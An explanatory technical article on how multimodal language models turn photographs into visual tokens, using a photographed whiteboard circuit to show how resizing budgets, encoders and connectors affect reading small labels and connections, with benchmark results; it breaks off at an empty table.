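# How multimodal language models attend to images and text, and how reliably they read photographed diagrams

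## What a multimodal language model is and what reading a diagram requires

A multimodal language model, or multimodal model for short, is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude all accept images. People use them to caption photographs, to turn a table in a PDF into editable text and, increasingly, to work with hand-drawn material, such as a photographed whiteboard with a problem to solve. Solving a problem from a photograph involves several tasks, and a model can do most of them well and still return a wrong answer.

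### How a language model produces text

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often tens of thousands of entries long. Each entry has an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) set during training. The model looks up each token's embedding and from then on works only with vectors.

The vectors pass through a stack of transformer layers. The transformer is a neural network design from 2017 that almost every large language model uses. In each layer, a step called attention compares every token with others in the sequence, gives each of them a weight, and mixes information from the heavily weighted ones into the token's own vector. In the sentence "the resistor is hot because it carries too much current", attention is how information about "resistor" can reach the vector for "it". A small network then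 transforms each vector separately. After many layers, the vector for a word carries a good deal of information about the words around it. One practical reason for the design's success, according to *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on these models, is that attention handles all positions in parallel, which suits modern graphics chips. Earlier recurrent networks worked through a text one token at a time.

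The stack's final output gives every token in the vocabulary an estimated probability of coming next. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This is next-token prediction, and a long answer takes many rounds of it. Training applies the same operation to existing text and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that came next gets a higher probability.

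### How an image joins the text

Software cuts a photograph into patches, which are small squares of pixels, and a network turns these into vectors called visual tokens, each standing for one patch or a small group of patches. Usually a visual token has the same length as a word embedding, so the program can place visual and word tokens in a single sequence and feed it to the backbone, the large transformer that processes both and generates the answer. Raschka's *Understanding Multimodal LLMs* describes this design and an alternative that keeps the image vectors out of the sequence and uses extra attention layers to bring information from them into the text tokens.

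A text token is an entry in a vocabulary, but in most current models a visual token is a vector that doesn't correspond to any vocabulary entry. These models therefore have no predefined visual token for "resistor symbol" or "two wires meeting", and must rely on patterns in the vectors' numbers to recognize them.

On the output side nothing changes. If v stands for the visual tokens and t₁ to tₙ for the tokens of the answer, Vo writes the probability of the whole answer as a product:

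p(t₁, …, tₙ | v) = p(t₁ | v) × p(t₂ | t₁, v) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁, v)

For brevity, the formula omits the user's typed question, which also belongs behind the bar. Every factor contains v, so the image stays available while the model writes. But every factor after the first also contains the tokens already written. If the answer opens by giving a resistor the wrong value, the model predicts everything after that with the wrong value in its input. It may use the image again to correct the error, but the procedure doesn't require it to. Because the training text was mostly fluent, the rest of the answer will usually be fluent even if the model misread the diagram.

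### A short history

Researchers developed the parts of this design over about three years. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, October 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer, which treats image patches the way a language model treats words. The design builds in very little about two-dimensional layout, so the model had to learn nearly all spatial relations between patches from data. When trained on 1.3 million images, it scored a few percentage points below comparable convolutional networks, then the standard tool for vision, but with about 300 million it matched or beat the best of them.

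*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which consists of an image network and a text network trained together on 400 million captioned images from the internet. The networks were trained to match the images in a large batch to their captions. CLIP performed as well as ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, on ResNet-50's own benchmark without using any of the benchmark's 1.28 million labelled training images.

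CLIP scores how well a text fits an image, but it cannot generate text. As Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Flamingo*, this helps only when someone supplies the candidate answers beforehand. Their own system, which DeepMind presented in April 2022, joined a vision network and a language model that had already been trained. They left both unchanged and trained only new layers between them. Flamingo accepted images and text in any order and answered in free text, so it could treat a question about a picture as a text prediction task. It beat the best specialised systems on six of sixteen benchmarks after seeing only 32 worked examples of each task.

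OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists photographs, diagrams and screenshots among the inputs the model could handle, gives no details of the architecture, and warns that the model was not fully reliable. Vision did not always improve its exam results. On the quantitative part of the Graduate Record Examination, GPT-4 scored 163 out of 170 with vision and 157 without, but on the AMC 10, a school mathematics contest, it scored 30 out of 150 with vision and 36 without.

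A month later, *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an open model. It showed that a single linear layer was enough to join CLIP's image network to an existing language model. The layer is one matrix multiplication that converts image vectors to the size of word embeddings. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's training conversations from captions and the coordinates of objects, without receiving the images.

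Flamingo and LLaVA added vision to a model that had already learned from text. From 2024 on, some developers trained on both from the start. In May 2024 OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* presented a single network trained across text, vision and audio. Meta described Chameleon the same month. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Chameleon AI model blends text and images*, Chameleon learned from text, images and code together and converted images into discrete tokens, so each visual token was an entry in a list. In *Beyond Language Modeling* (March 2026), Tong, Fan and colleagues trained models from scratch on text, images and video in controlled experiments, and found that vision needs considerably more data than language. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (July 2026) describes models with no separately trained vision network, in which one layer converts image patches directly into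 vectors. It reports a training mixture of 250 billion text tokens and 75 billion tokens of multimodal data.

Such models are usually called "native", but the word's meaning varies. *More Than Seeing* (October 2026) reserves it for a single model trained from scratch on images and text mixed together. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any model that integrates images deeply enough into the backbone. This survey counts Meta's Llama 4 (April 2025) and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) as native, though both keep a dedicated vision network, which it reports is still the dominant arrangement.

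### Four tasks in one photograph

The example throughout is a small circuit drawn on a whiteboard. A wire runs from a 12 V source to a resistor marked R1 = 4 Ω, then splits into two branches, one through R2 = 6 Ω and the other through R3 = 12 Ω. The branches rejoin, and the wire returns to the source. R1 is therefore in series with the parallel combination of R2 and R3. The user photographs the board and types "solve this".

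The model has to read the labels, which means transcribing the text, symbols and numbers on the board. Even in this small drawing, the number 12 appears twice, once as a voltage and once as a resistance, so the numbers are of little use until each is matched to the right symbol. If the model misreads the 6 beside R2 as an 8, it may make no further mistakes and still solve the wrong circuit.

The model also has to work out the diagram's structure, meaning what is connected to, contained in or placed beside what. The labels alone don't show this, since the same source and three resistors could also be connected in a single loop. In denser drawings, the model must also distinguish wires that cross without connecting from wires that join. A model that reads all three resistors as connected one after another will add them up to 22 Ω and calculate the wrong current, even though its units are correct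 and its working is tidy.

The model must also infer what the user wants. "Solve this" could mean finding the current leaving the source, the voltage across the parallel pair, or the current in each branch. If the user needed the current through R3, a correct derivation of the current leaving the source doesn't answer their question.

The last step is computation, in which the model chooses the physical laws, writes the equations and solves them. One mistake with a fraction while combining R2 and R3 makes the final answer wrong, although the explanation around it may still be clear and well written.

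A perception error is a wrong reading of what the image shows, such as a wrong label or a wrong connection. A reasoning error is a wrong inference or calculation from a correct reading. The user sees only the final answer, so the two can look the same. They need different remedies, because a sharper photograph may correct a misread digit but will not fix an algebra mistake.

Errors in the four tasks also compound. If each task succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others (an unrealistic assumption), all four would succeed only about 81% of the time.

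Tests on circuit diagrams support this division. In *CircuitSense*, Akbari, Gao and colleagues (2025) scored eight models on separate tasks, including counting and identifying components, listing which components connect to each other, and deriving formulas. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 100% on components and 70% on connections, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 90% and 24%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100% on both. Yet none of the commercial models reached 19% on deriving symbolic formulas from the diagrams, so Gemini's difficulty, at least, was mostly with something other than reading components and connections. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are out of date as a guide to current models, but the gaps between tasks are still informative.

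Reading connections has remained a separate difficulty for some later models. *Circuit-MLLM* (September 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 frequently struggled with densely routed circuits. The paper presents a rival model and supports this claim with selected examples, which are weak evidence of how often the failure occurs.

*CircuitReason-1k* (Yang, An and colleagues, August 2026) provides better evidence for the whole chain. It tested nine models on 1,000 university textbook problems, each with at least one circuit diagram. The best model, GPT-5.6-sol, solved 84.8%. Some of the failures the paper describes closely match the tasks above. In one problem, the correct answer was 3 A, the current in a shared branch, but a model answered 1 A, an intermediate quantity from the same circuit. In another, a model dropped a factor of one half and answered 25 W instead of 12.5 W.

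Every model did worse on problems with long chains of dependent steps than on routine multi-step ones, as would be expected if early mistakes carry through to the end. GPT-5.6-sol dropped from 88.1% to 80.1%. But the shortest problems were not the easiest. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 75.3% of those and 80.4% of the long ones, so chain length cannot fully explain the results. Perhaps some short problems depend on one awkward reading of the figure, but we can't tell from the scores because Yang and colleagues graded only final answers. Their figures were also clean, cut from textbook PDFs at about 340 dots per inch, with none of the glare, tilt or handwriting of a photographed whiteboard.

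## How a photograph is resized and cut into visual tokens

A phone photograph of the whiteboard circuit might measure 4032 by 3024 pixels, about 12 million in all, with the 6 beside R2 40 pixels high. Software has to convert these pixels into visual tokens before the backbone can process them, and many systems shrink the picture first. Detail lost in shrinking can't be recovered unless the system lets the model get a crop of the original file.

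### From pixels to vectors

Each pixel consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue. To shrink the photograph, software computes each new pixel as a weighted average of the old pixels it replaces. It then cuts the smaller image into square patches. A patch 16 pixels on each side holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers.

Flattening puts those numbers into one list, row by row. Vertically adjacent pixels end up 48 places apart. This does no harm because every patch uses the same order and the next step has a separate weight for each place in the list.

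The next step is a linear projection. It multiplies the list x by a matrix E and adds a constant vector b:

z = Ex + b

Training sets the numbers in E and b. If the model works with vectors of length 1,024, E has 1,024 rows and 768 columns, and each entry of z is a weighted sum of all the pixel values in the patch. One row of weights might produce a large number when a dark horizontal stroke crosses the middle of the patch, and another when the patch contains a corner. The model applies the same matrix to every patch, so z carries no information about the patch's position in the picture, and the model has to add that separately.

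In most current models, a vision encoder then processes the patch vectors, and many models merge neighbouring vectors afterwards. In Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, a two-layer network compresses each 2 × 2 block of vectors into one visual token of the length the backbone expects (Qwen team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). This cuts the number of vectors to a quarter, but each visual token must then describe four patches, or a square of 32 × 32 pixels if the patches are 16 pixels wide.

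For an image H pixels high and W pixels wide, with patch side p and merge factor m, the number of visual tokens is

N = (H/(p·m)) × (W/(p·m))

With p = 16 and m = 2, the whiteboard photo gives 94.5 rows of 126 tokens. A system that drops the half row produces 11,844 tokens, while one that pads it to a full row produces 11,970. The typed request "solve this" adds two or three tokens.

These visual tokens are continuous, meaning the numbers in each vector can take any value, so a small change in a patch changes its vector slightly. To produce discrete tokens like Chameleon's, software compares the vector for a piece of the image with a fixed list of vectors, called a codebook, and keeps only the number of the nearest entry. The backbone can then generate image tokens the same way it generates words, but keeping only the nearest entry loses detail. With a codebook of 8,192 entries, for instance,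 each choice carries 13 bits of information. If a patch with a faint minus sign and an empty patch have the same nearest entry, the backbone receives identical input for both.

### What a token budget does to small marks

Nearly 12,000 tokens for one picture is more than many systems allow. The count grows with the picture's area, so to reduce it from N to a budget of B tokens, software has to multiply each side by about √(B/N). For a budget of 1,500, this is √(1,500/11,844), or about 0.36. The photo shrinks to roughly 1,435 by 1,076 pixels, and the 6 beside R2 shrinks to 14 pixels, which is less than the side of one patch and less than half the side of the square that one visual token covers.

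A digit smaller than a patch can still be legible. Ordinary text on a computer screen is often no taller than 14 pixels, and a patch's 768 numbers are more than enough to record a digit's shape. But the grid is placed without regard to what is in the image, so it may split a digit across four patches, and the model then receives the digit in four pieces.

The smaller marks around the digits are more easily lost. An exponent or subscript at 60% of the digit's height shrinks from 24 pixels to 8 or 9, and at that size the gap that distinguishes a 6 from an 8 may be one pixel wide. A minus sign drawn with a 3-pixel stroke ends up about one pixel thick. If the stroke falls across two rows of the new grid, averaging turns it into two grey rows, which may hardly stand out from the background on a glossy board with a dry marker. A decimal point 5 pixels across shrinks to about 2. Losing any of these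 marks changes the problem, but the result can still look like a valid one.

Resizing also degrades thin lines and small marks in the diagram. The dot showing that two crossing wires connect might shrink from 10 pixels to 3 or 4. A 6-pixel gap between neighbouring wires becomes 2 pixels, and the gaps in a dashed line can fill with grey. OpenAI's list of its models' known limitations includes small text, which it advises users to enlarge, and graphs in which solid, dashed and dotted lines mean different things.

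### Fixed size, tiles and dynamic resolution

The simplest way to control the token count is to give every image the same size. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, October 2026) describes how two families of open models, InternVL and Qwen-VL, moved away from this. The original Qwen-VL resized every image to 448 × 448 pixels. At that size, the 6 on the whiteboard is about 6 pixels high, and it is slightly squashed because the wide photo has to fit into a square.

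InternVL switched to tiling in version 1.5. Software chooses a grid of tiles whose proportions match the photo's, resizes the photo to fill the grid, and cuts it into tiles of 448 × 448 pixels. The vision encoder turns each tile separately into 1,024 vectors. Pixel unshuffle then joins each 2 × 2 group of vectors into one longer vector, which leaves 256 tokens per tile. The formula above gives the same number for p = 14 and m = 2, since 448/28 = 16 and 16 × 16 = 256.

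With a limit of 12 tiles, the whiteboard photo is resized to 1792 × 1344 pixels and cut into a 4 by 3 grid, so the 6 is about 18 pixels high. The model also receives a small copy of the whole picture as a thirteenth tile, which brings the total to 3,328 tokens. The copy is useful because tile edges cut through the drawing. The wire from the source to R1 may start in one tile and end in another, and the encoder never processes the two halves together. In the small copy the wire is in one piece, but the labels are tiny.

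The grid follows the photo's proportions, so a 400 × 300 copy of the photo also gets 12 tiles. Software enlarges the copy to fill them, and the backbone receives the same number of tokens but far less information.

Qwen2-VL introduced dynamic resolution in 2024. Its encoder accepts images of almost any size, so software can resize the whole photo without cutting it into tiles, and the number of tokens rises in small steps with the number of pixels. If each token covers a 32-pixel square, the 400 × 300 copy becomes about 120 tokens and the full photo nearly 12,000. Encoding large images takes a lot of computation, which Qwen2.5-VL reduced by having patches attend mostly to others within the same window of the image.

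### Current limits at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

The companies charge for image tokens, so they publish how they count them. The rules below apply to the programming interfaces that other software uses to send images to a model. An app may shrink or compress a photo before sending it.

As of 20 October 2026, OpenAI divides an image into 32-pixel patches and counts partial patches at the edges as whole ones. For GPT-6 Astra, the default setting keeps the whiteboard photo at full size. The photo then needs 126 × 95 = 11,970 patches, which OpenAI multiplies by 1.2 and bills as 14,364 tokens. The "high" setting allows fewer patches than the default, at most 2,500, which shrinks the 6 to about 18 pixels high. The "low" setting fits the photo into a 512-pixel square, which shrinks the 6 to 5 pixels high.

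The interface rejects images that need more than 30,000 patches instead of shrinking them to fit. In an example from OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, a 6000 × 6000 image sent to GPT-5.6 needs 35,344 patches at original size and 2,500 at the "high" setting. Switching to "high" gets the image accepted but shrinks each side to about 27% of its original length. A user who resized the image by hand to 5,536 pixels a side would stay within the limit and keep 92% of the length.

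Budgets were much smaller until recently, and some still are. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Images and vision* listed a limit of 1,536 patches for several models, including GPT-5.2. Its worked example reduces an image of 1800 × 2400 pixels to 1056 × 1408. The whiteboard photo has the same proportions in landscape, so it would have shrunk to 1408 × 1056 and the digit to 14 pixels, as in the calculation above. By October the limit for GPT-5.2 was 6,144 patches. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 follow an older rule based on tiles, which shrinks the photo to 1024 × 768 and the digit to 10 pixels.

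Anthropic's models divide an image into patches of 28 × 28 pixels, and each patch counts as one visual token. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, Claude 4.7 and later models accept up to 4,784 tokens and 2,576 pixels on the long side, while earlier models accept up to 1,568 tokens and 1,568 pixels. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the exact resizing procedure, with code. The procedure finds the largest size with the same proportions that satisfies both limits, then pads the right and bottom edges so that the width and height are multiples of 28. On a recent model, it resizes the whiteboard photo to 2212 × 1659 pixels, which gives 79 × 60 = 4,740 tokens after padding, and a digit in the resized photo measures 22 pixels.

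An image within the side-length limit is still shrunk if it exceeds the token limit. One of Anthropic's examples is a scanned A4 page of 1075 × 1520 pixels. Both sides are under the 1,568-pixel limit, but the page needs 2,145 tokens, so an older model receives it at 924 × 1307.

Google sets the number of tokens directly. Its *Media resolution* lists settings of about 280, 560, 1,120 and 2,240 tokens per image for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4, with 1,120 as the default. At the default, each token covers about 104 × 104 pixels of the original whiteboard photo, more than six times the area of the digit.

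| Model and setting | Photo after resizing | Visual tokens | Height of the 6 | Area of the original photo per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 4032 × 3024 | 11,970 | 40 px | 32 × 32 px |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | about 1830 × 1370 | just under 2,500 | 18 px | 70 × 70 px |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2212 × 1659 | 4,740 | 22 px | 51 × 51 px |
| Earlier Claude models | 1269 × 952 | 1,564 | 13 px | 89 × 89 px |
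| Gemini 3 and 4, default | – | about 1,120 | – | 104 × 104 px |

The table doesn't show which model reads images best, because a token is a long vector that can describe more than one digit, and a better encoder may get more out of fewer tokens. Google reports that quality for PDFs typically levels off at 560 tokens, and that 1,120 rarely improves the transcription of standard documents. That may not hold for a whiteboard with small subscripts, which isn't a standard document, and the only way to find out is to try both settings on it.

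### How much a larger budget helps

Removing some visual tokens is one way to measure their value. *PACE* (2026), a paper from ByteDance and two Chinese research institutions, tests models with software that discards visual tokens partway through the backbone. With a quarter of its tokens left, Qwen3-VL fell from 76.9 to 70.2 on AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams, and from 61.3 to 34.5 on MathVista, which contains mathematical questions about figures. With three quarters left, it still scored only 39.8 on MathVista. Most of the MathVista drop therefore came with the first quarter removed, which looks more like a side effect of the removal than a gradual loss of detail. The paper's aim was to show that models without a vision encoder tolerate removal better, so it isn't the best guide to how much Qwen3-VL's scores would fall if the number of tokens were reduced carefully.

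Zhao and colleagues instead varied the image size without changing the models. They tested 26 InternVL and Qwen-VL models on four sets of multiple-choice questions about high-resolution images, mostly of real scenes, with some documents and charts. They resized the images so that the long side had a set length, from 224 to 2,048 pixels, or up to 4,096 for one question set. In total, they tested 650 combinations of model, image size and question set, covering about 537,000 answers. All the models are open and have at most 72 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to GPT-6 Astra or to current Claude and Gemini models.

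They then fitted a formula to the error rates, which they call the Separable Law:

L = e∞ + A/N^α + B/R^β

L is the share of questions a model gets wrong, N is the number of parameters in its backbone, and R is the number of visual tokens. The term A/N^α is the error that a larger backbone would remove, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as the backbone grows. Similarly, B/R^β is the error that more visual tokens would remove, and β sets how quickly it shrinks as tokens are added. The floor e∞ is the error that would remain with an unlimited backbone and unlimited tokens. Adding the terms instead of multiplying them assumes that extra tokens remove the same amount of error whatever the size of the backbone. The data support this assumption fairly well, since a version that multiplies the two effects had 53% more squared error.

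In the fit for Qwen3-VL on V* Bench, which asks about tiny details in crowded photographs, image resolution was the main constraint. For a backbone of 6.6 billion parameters and 1,135 visual tokens, the formula predicts that 28.8% of answers will be wrong. The floor contributes 0.1 percentage points of that error, the backbone term 5.7 and the visual-token term 23.0. Four times as many visual tokens would lower the error to 20.5%, while a backbone four times as large would lower it only to 25.6% and take more compute to run.

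Averages like these hide large differences between questions. Zhao and colleagues followed each question through all the sizes of each model series, which gave 19,890 trajectories. In 20.0% of them, accuracy was above 90%. In another 49.4%, accuracy was between 20% and 90% and changed with model size. In the remaining 30.7%, it stayed below 20%.

Chance alone doesn't explain the low accuracy in the last group. When the researchers sorted questions using half the configurations and checked them on the other half, accuracy in this group was 7% to 9%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the models seem to favor particular wrong answers. The evidence doesn't show that all these questions are hopeless, however. Between the smallest and largest configurations, the probability of the correct option rose by more than 0.05 for about a third of the group and fell by as much for slightly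 fewer. In a follow-up analysis, only 9.5% of the trajectories met a stricter test that required a low probability for the correct option at the largest configurations and almost no response to scale.

The skill a question tested, such as counting or reading text, accounted for 37% of the variation in the fitted floors, while the type of scene accounted for 8%. Reasoning about aerial photographs had a floor of 78%. For most types of scene, the floor for reading text was 0.1%, the lowest value the fitting procedure allowed.

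This is somewhat encouraging for someone with a photographed diagram. A near-zero floor means that the fitted curve keeps falling, but it can fall very slowly. The median β for Qwen-VL was 0.17, so halving the visual-token term takes about 59 times as many tokens. The questions were about text in scenes, charts and documents, and the study did not test whether a model can follow the wires between a diagram's labels. The skill labels also came from GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model.

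The two families differed most in their response to visual tokens. Between the smallest and largest shared image sizes, Qwen-VL's token count grew by a factor of 34 to 88, depending on the series and question set. InternVL's typically grew by a factor of only 1.22, because its tiling rule left the number of tiles unchanged for 70% of questions. The fitted β was far higher for InternVL than for Qwen-VL, with a median of 4.66 across the three fits that gave a usable value. The other nine hit the upper limit of 10.

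This result probably arises because larger inputs gave InternVL sharper tiles, and so fewer errors, while the token count hardly changed. The formula includes only the token count, so fitting it attributes the whole improvement to a few extra tokens and makes each one look enormously valuable. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that such a narrow range of token counts is not enough to determine the exponent. They recommend using extra computing power for more visual tokens in Qwen-VL and for a larger backbone in InternVL. With InternVL, too, a user who has a small, blurry image of a whiteboard should send a larger original if there is one, even though the token count and the bill may stay the same.

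## Vision encoders, connectors and models without an encoder

Linear projection gives each patch a vector that depends only on that patch's pixels. In the whiteboard photo, a patch with one dark horizontal stroke could show a piece of wire, a minus sign or the top of a 7, and you can tell which only from the surrounding patches. A vision encoder is usually a transformer in which patches attend to one another. Its output vector for the stroke can therefore include information about the resistor to the right and the corner to the left, before the model combines the image with any text.

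### How developers train an encoder

The most common method is contrastive training, CLIP's way of matching images to captions. For a batch of n images and n captions, the two networks turn each image and each caption into a single vector, and sᵢⱼ is a score for how similar image i is to caption j. The loss for image i, which training tries to lower, is

ℓᵢ = −log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + exp(sᵢ₂) + … + exp(sᵢₙ)) )

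The fraction is the probability that the networks assign to the right caption out of all n. In a batch of four, if the right caption scores 5 and the others score 2, the fraction is 0.87 and the loss is 0.14. If one of the wrong captions also scores 5, the fraction drops to 0.48 and the loss rises to 0.74. A second loss applies the same formula to each caption, with the n images as the candidates. SigLIP, a later variant from Google, classifies each image-caption pair separately as a match or a mismatch.

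This training favors details that help tell captions apart. The caption "A circuit diagram with three resistors" fits the whiteboard circuit, but it fits three resistors in a single loop equally well. If the batch contains no other circuit, recognizing that the picture shows a circuit is enough to match it to its caption. The training therefore does little to make the networks record which wires connect. The loss also compares whole images with whole captions, so it only indirectly trains the vectors for individual patches, which a multimodal model will use later.

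Captioning is another way to train the encoder. A small text network writes the caption from the encoder's patch vectors, and training uses the errors in the caption to adjust both networks. The encoder then has to preserve everything the caption mentions, but not what captions leave out. Some developers use no text and train the encoder to produce consistent vectors for different crops of the same picture.

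Instead of being trained separately, the encoder can also start with random weights and learn together with the backbone, from the backbone's errors in predicting text. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) names Moonshot's Kimi K3 as a recent example. Kimi K3's encoder has 27 layers and about 400 million parameters.

Many developers combine the approaches. Alibaba's Qwen team started from SigLIP 2 and continued training it on images of varying sizes. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, the team next trained only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens, and then trained the encoder, connector and backbone together. The extra encoder training raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of naming the main object in a photo, only from 84.2% to 84.6%. But when the team attached each encoder to the same 1.7-billion-parameter language model, the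 score on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, was 58.7 with the original encoder and 66.1 with the further-trained one. ImageNet accuracy is evidently a poor guide to how useful an encoder is in a multimodal model.

### Connectors

The encoder's output vectors rarely have the length the backbone requires, and there may be too many of them. The connector fixes one or both problems.

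LLaVA's single linear layer turns each patch's vector into one visual token. If the tokens are at least as long as the original vectors, the layer can preserve all the information, but the backbone has to process a token for every patch. Qwen3-VL's connector merges four vectors into one token. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a connector in StepFun's model that merges sixteen. The resulting token is less than sixteen times as long as an encoder vector, so the connector has to discard some information, which could include a small exponent beside a large digit.

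Query-based compression fixes the number of tokens in advance. BLIP-2, a 2023 system from Salesforce, has 32 query vectors, which are learned in training and are the same for every picture. Each query attends to all the patch vectors and collects a weighted mixture of them, so a picture of any size becomes 32 tokens. That may be plenty for a photo of a dog, but a dense diagram with 60 labels also has to fit into 32 tokens. No query is tied to a fixed place in the picture, so information about where each label stood survives only if the queries' outputs encode it.

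Flamingo compresses each image to 64 vectors in a similar way, but it never puts them into the text sequence. New cross-attention layers sit between the layers of the language model instead. In each of them, a text token's vector h is compared with the visual vectors V, and a weighted mixture A(h, V) of the visual information is added to it:

h′ = h + tanh(α) · A(h, V)

The number α starts at zero, so tanh(α) is also zero and the system initially behaves exactly like the original language model. Visual information enters as α moves away from zero during training. The number of text vectors stays the same, which keeps the sequence short, and the token for "R3" can collect different visual information from the token for "source". However, the language model's layers never update the visual vectors. If the encoder and the compression step haven't preserved the connection between two wires, the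 later layers cannot recover it from the patches.

### DeepStack

The designs described so far usually pass on the encoder's final output, but its earlier layers may hold finer detail. Qwen3-VL uses DeepStack to give the backbone access to those layers. It takes vectors from three intermediate levels of the encoder, passes each set through its own connector, and adds the results to the visual tokens' vectors at the first three layers of the backbone. This doesn't lengthen the sequence, but the backbone may not always be able to separate the fine detail from the information it was added to.

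The Qwen team tested DeepStack by training an internal model on 200 billion tokens with and without it. With DeepStack, the average over eleven benchmarks rose from 74.7 to 76.0. Scores rose from 81.0 to 83.6 on OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, and from 71.9 to 74.2 on a set of questions about infographics. The team attributes the gains to the extra fine detail.

StepFun tried DeepStack and left it out. Training converged faster with it, but the company found no meaningful gain on benchmarks. Its ten scores average 42.8 both with and without DeepStack. The OCRBench score rose from 69.3 to 71.2, a gain close to the Qwen team's. The V* Bench score fell from 38.2 to 36.6, but that benchmark has only 191 questions, so the drop amounts to three answers. The two companies' results are therefore more alike than their decisions about DeepStack suggest. Both companies found a small improvement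 in reading text, but neither gives results from repeated runs, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was due to chance.

Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, tested which of the injected vectors a trained model relies on. They recolored objects in 64 photographs from red to blue, producing 128 edited pictures. They then sent the original picture through one entry point and the edited one through the other, and asked the model for the object's color. In Qwen3-VL's 8B and 32B models, editing only the main entry, where the ordinary visual tokens arrive, changed 65% to 74% of the answers, while editing only the later entries changed none. In the original DeepStack model from 2024, editing the main entry changed 5% of the answers and editing the later ones changed 63%. Unlike Qwen3-VL's, its later entries carry higher-resolution crops,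 with four times as many tokens as the main view.

Qwen3-VL's later entries can still help. In a test about the direction of stripes, the researchers blurred the picture at both entries until each model lost 50 percentage points of accuracy. Supplying a sharp picture to the later entries alone recovered 48 of those points in the 32B model but only 8 in the 8B model. Neither model recovered much on reading short text or answering questions about documents. This fits poorly with the idea that the later entries carry the fine detail that helps Qwen3-VL read. Perhaps DeepStack helps mainly during training, which would agree with StepFun's faster convergence, but no one has tested that directly.

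A model also doesn't necessarily need the entry it follows when the two conflict. Du and colleagues removed one entry at a time from the original DeepStack model and asked it about objects' attributes, such as color. Accuracy was 79.5% with both entries and at least 76.1% with either one alone.

### Models without an encoder

Fuyu-8B, which Adept released in 2023, has no vision encoder. A linear layer converts each patch and passes it straight to the backbone, whose layers must relate the patches to one another. Google's Gemma 4 (2026) also projects patches directly. Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, uses four small layers that combine neighbouring pixels in stages. Its successor, Inkling 2 Small, uses a 292-million-parameter encoder instead.

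One attraction of models without an encoder is that no network trained on captions can drop detail before the backbone receives it. A patch of 14 × 14 pixels has 588 numbers, which fit into a vector of length 2,048, but a patch of 48 × 48 pixels has 6,912, which a projection to the same length has to compress.

Models without an encoder learn to use the picture. *More Than Seeing* trained pairs of these models that differed only in whether they received image patches or blank padding. Without the images, the error in predicting the accompanying text was 3.4% higher at the smallest training budget and 8.1% higher at the largest. The images therefore helped more at the largest budget, but the study didn't include models with an encoder for comparison.

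Tong and colleagues compared raw pixels with pretrained encoders and found that raw pixels came fairly close in answering questions about images. But their backbone had separate feed-forward networks (the part of each layer that transforms vectors one at a time) for visual and text tokens, so even the raw-pixel version had parameters reserved for vision. This may be why it did so well.

### Which part of an encoder matters

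A conventional vision encoder combines three design choices: it is pretrained, it has parameters that only visual tokens use, and it processes visual tokens before they are combined with text tokens. Kimi K3 drops the first choice and an encoder-free model drops all three, so comparing finished models can't show which choice makes the difference. Brown and colleagues set out to test the choices one at a time.

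The researchers trained every model from scratch on the same sources of text and images, with backbones of 0.6 to 6.4 billion parameters. They gave competing designs the same lifetime compute, which is the sum of the arithmetic operations in all training stages:

C(lifetime) = C(encoder pretraining) + C(text-only training) + C(multimodal training)

A model that skips one of these stages has more of the training total left for the others. Earlier comparisons usually didn't count the training of a pretrained encoder, although SigLIP 2, for example, was trained on 40 billion image-text samples. The training total excludes a final round of instruction tuning, which prepared each model for 16 benchmarks of questions about images.

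Pretraining the encoder was optional. With a 1.7-billion-parameter backbone, an encoder trained from scratch averaged 49.0% on the benchmarks. Four pretrained encoders scored between 47.2% and 49.3%; one was trained by contrastive matching, two by different forms of captioning and one without text. Their pretraining used 15% of the total compute, and results were clearly worse when pretraining used 60%. The contrastive encoder scored 47.5% when it was trained further and 45.5% when it was frozen.

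In a separate experiment, the researchers didn't count pretraining toward the total and made it more than six times as long, but it still didn't help. ImageNet accuracy rose from 80.4% to 84.4%, while the average score on the image questions fell from 43.2% to 41.6%. With an encoder trained from scratch, that average was 43.5%.

StepFun, by contrast, concluded from its own test that language alignment is a prerequisite for efficient training. It compared an encoder already aligned with a language model against DINOv3, which learned from images alone. The aligned encoder scored 70.1 on OCRBench, and DINOv3 scored 57.6. StepFun's conclusion seems too strong, since Brown and colleagues trained an encoder from scratch without first aligning it with language. The two encoders StepFun compared also differed in other ways, including their training data. However, Brown and colleagues pretrained their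 encoders on the same images they used later, so a released encoder trained on additional data might still offer an advantage.

Parameters reserved for vision made a much larger difference. The table shows results for the 1.7-billion-parameter backbone, all at the same compute budget, which is lower than the one used for the 49.0% result. Every design except the one in the second row adds 0.4 billion parameters.

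| Where the extra parameters are | Tokens that use them | Average on image questions | Text in images and charts |
|---|---|---|---|
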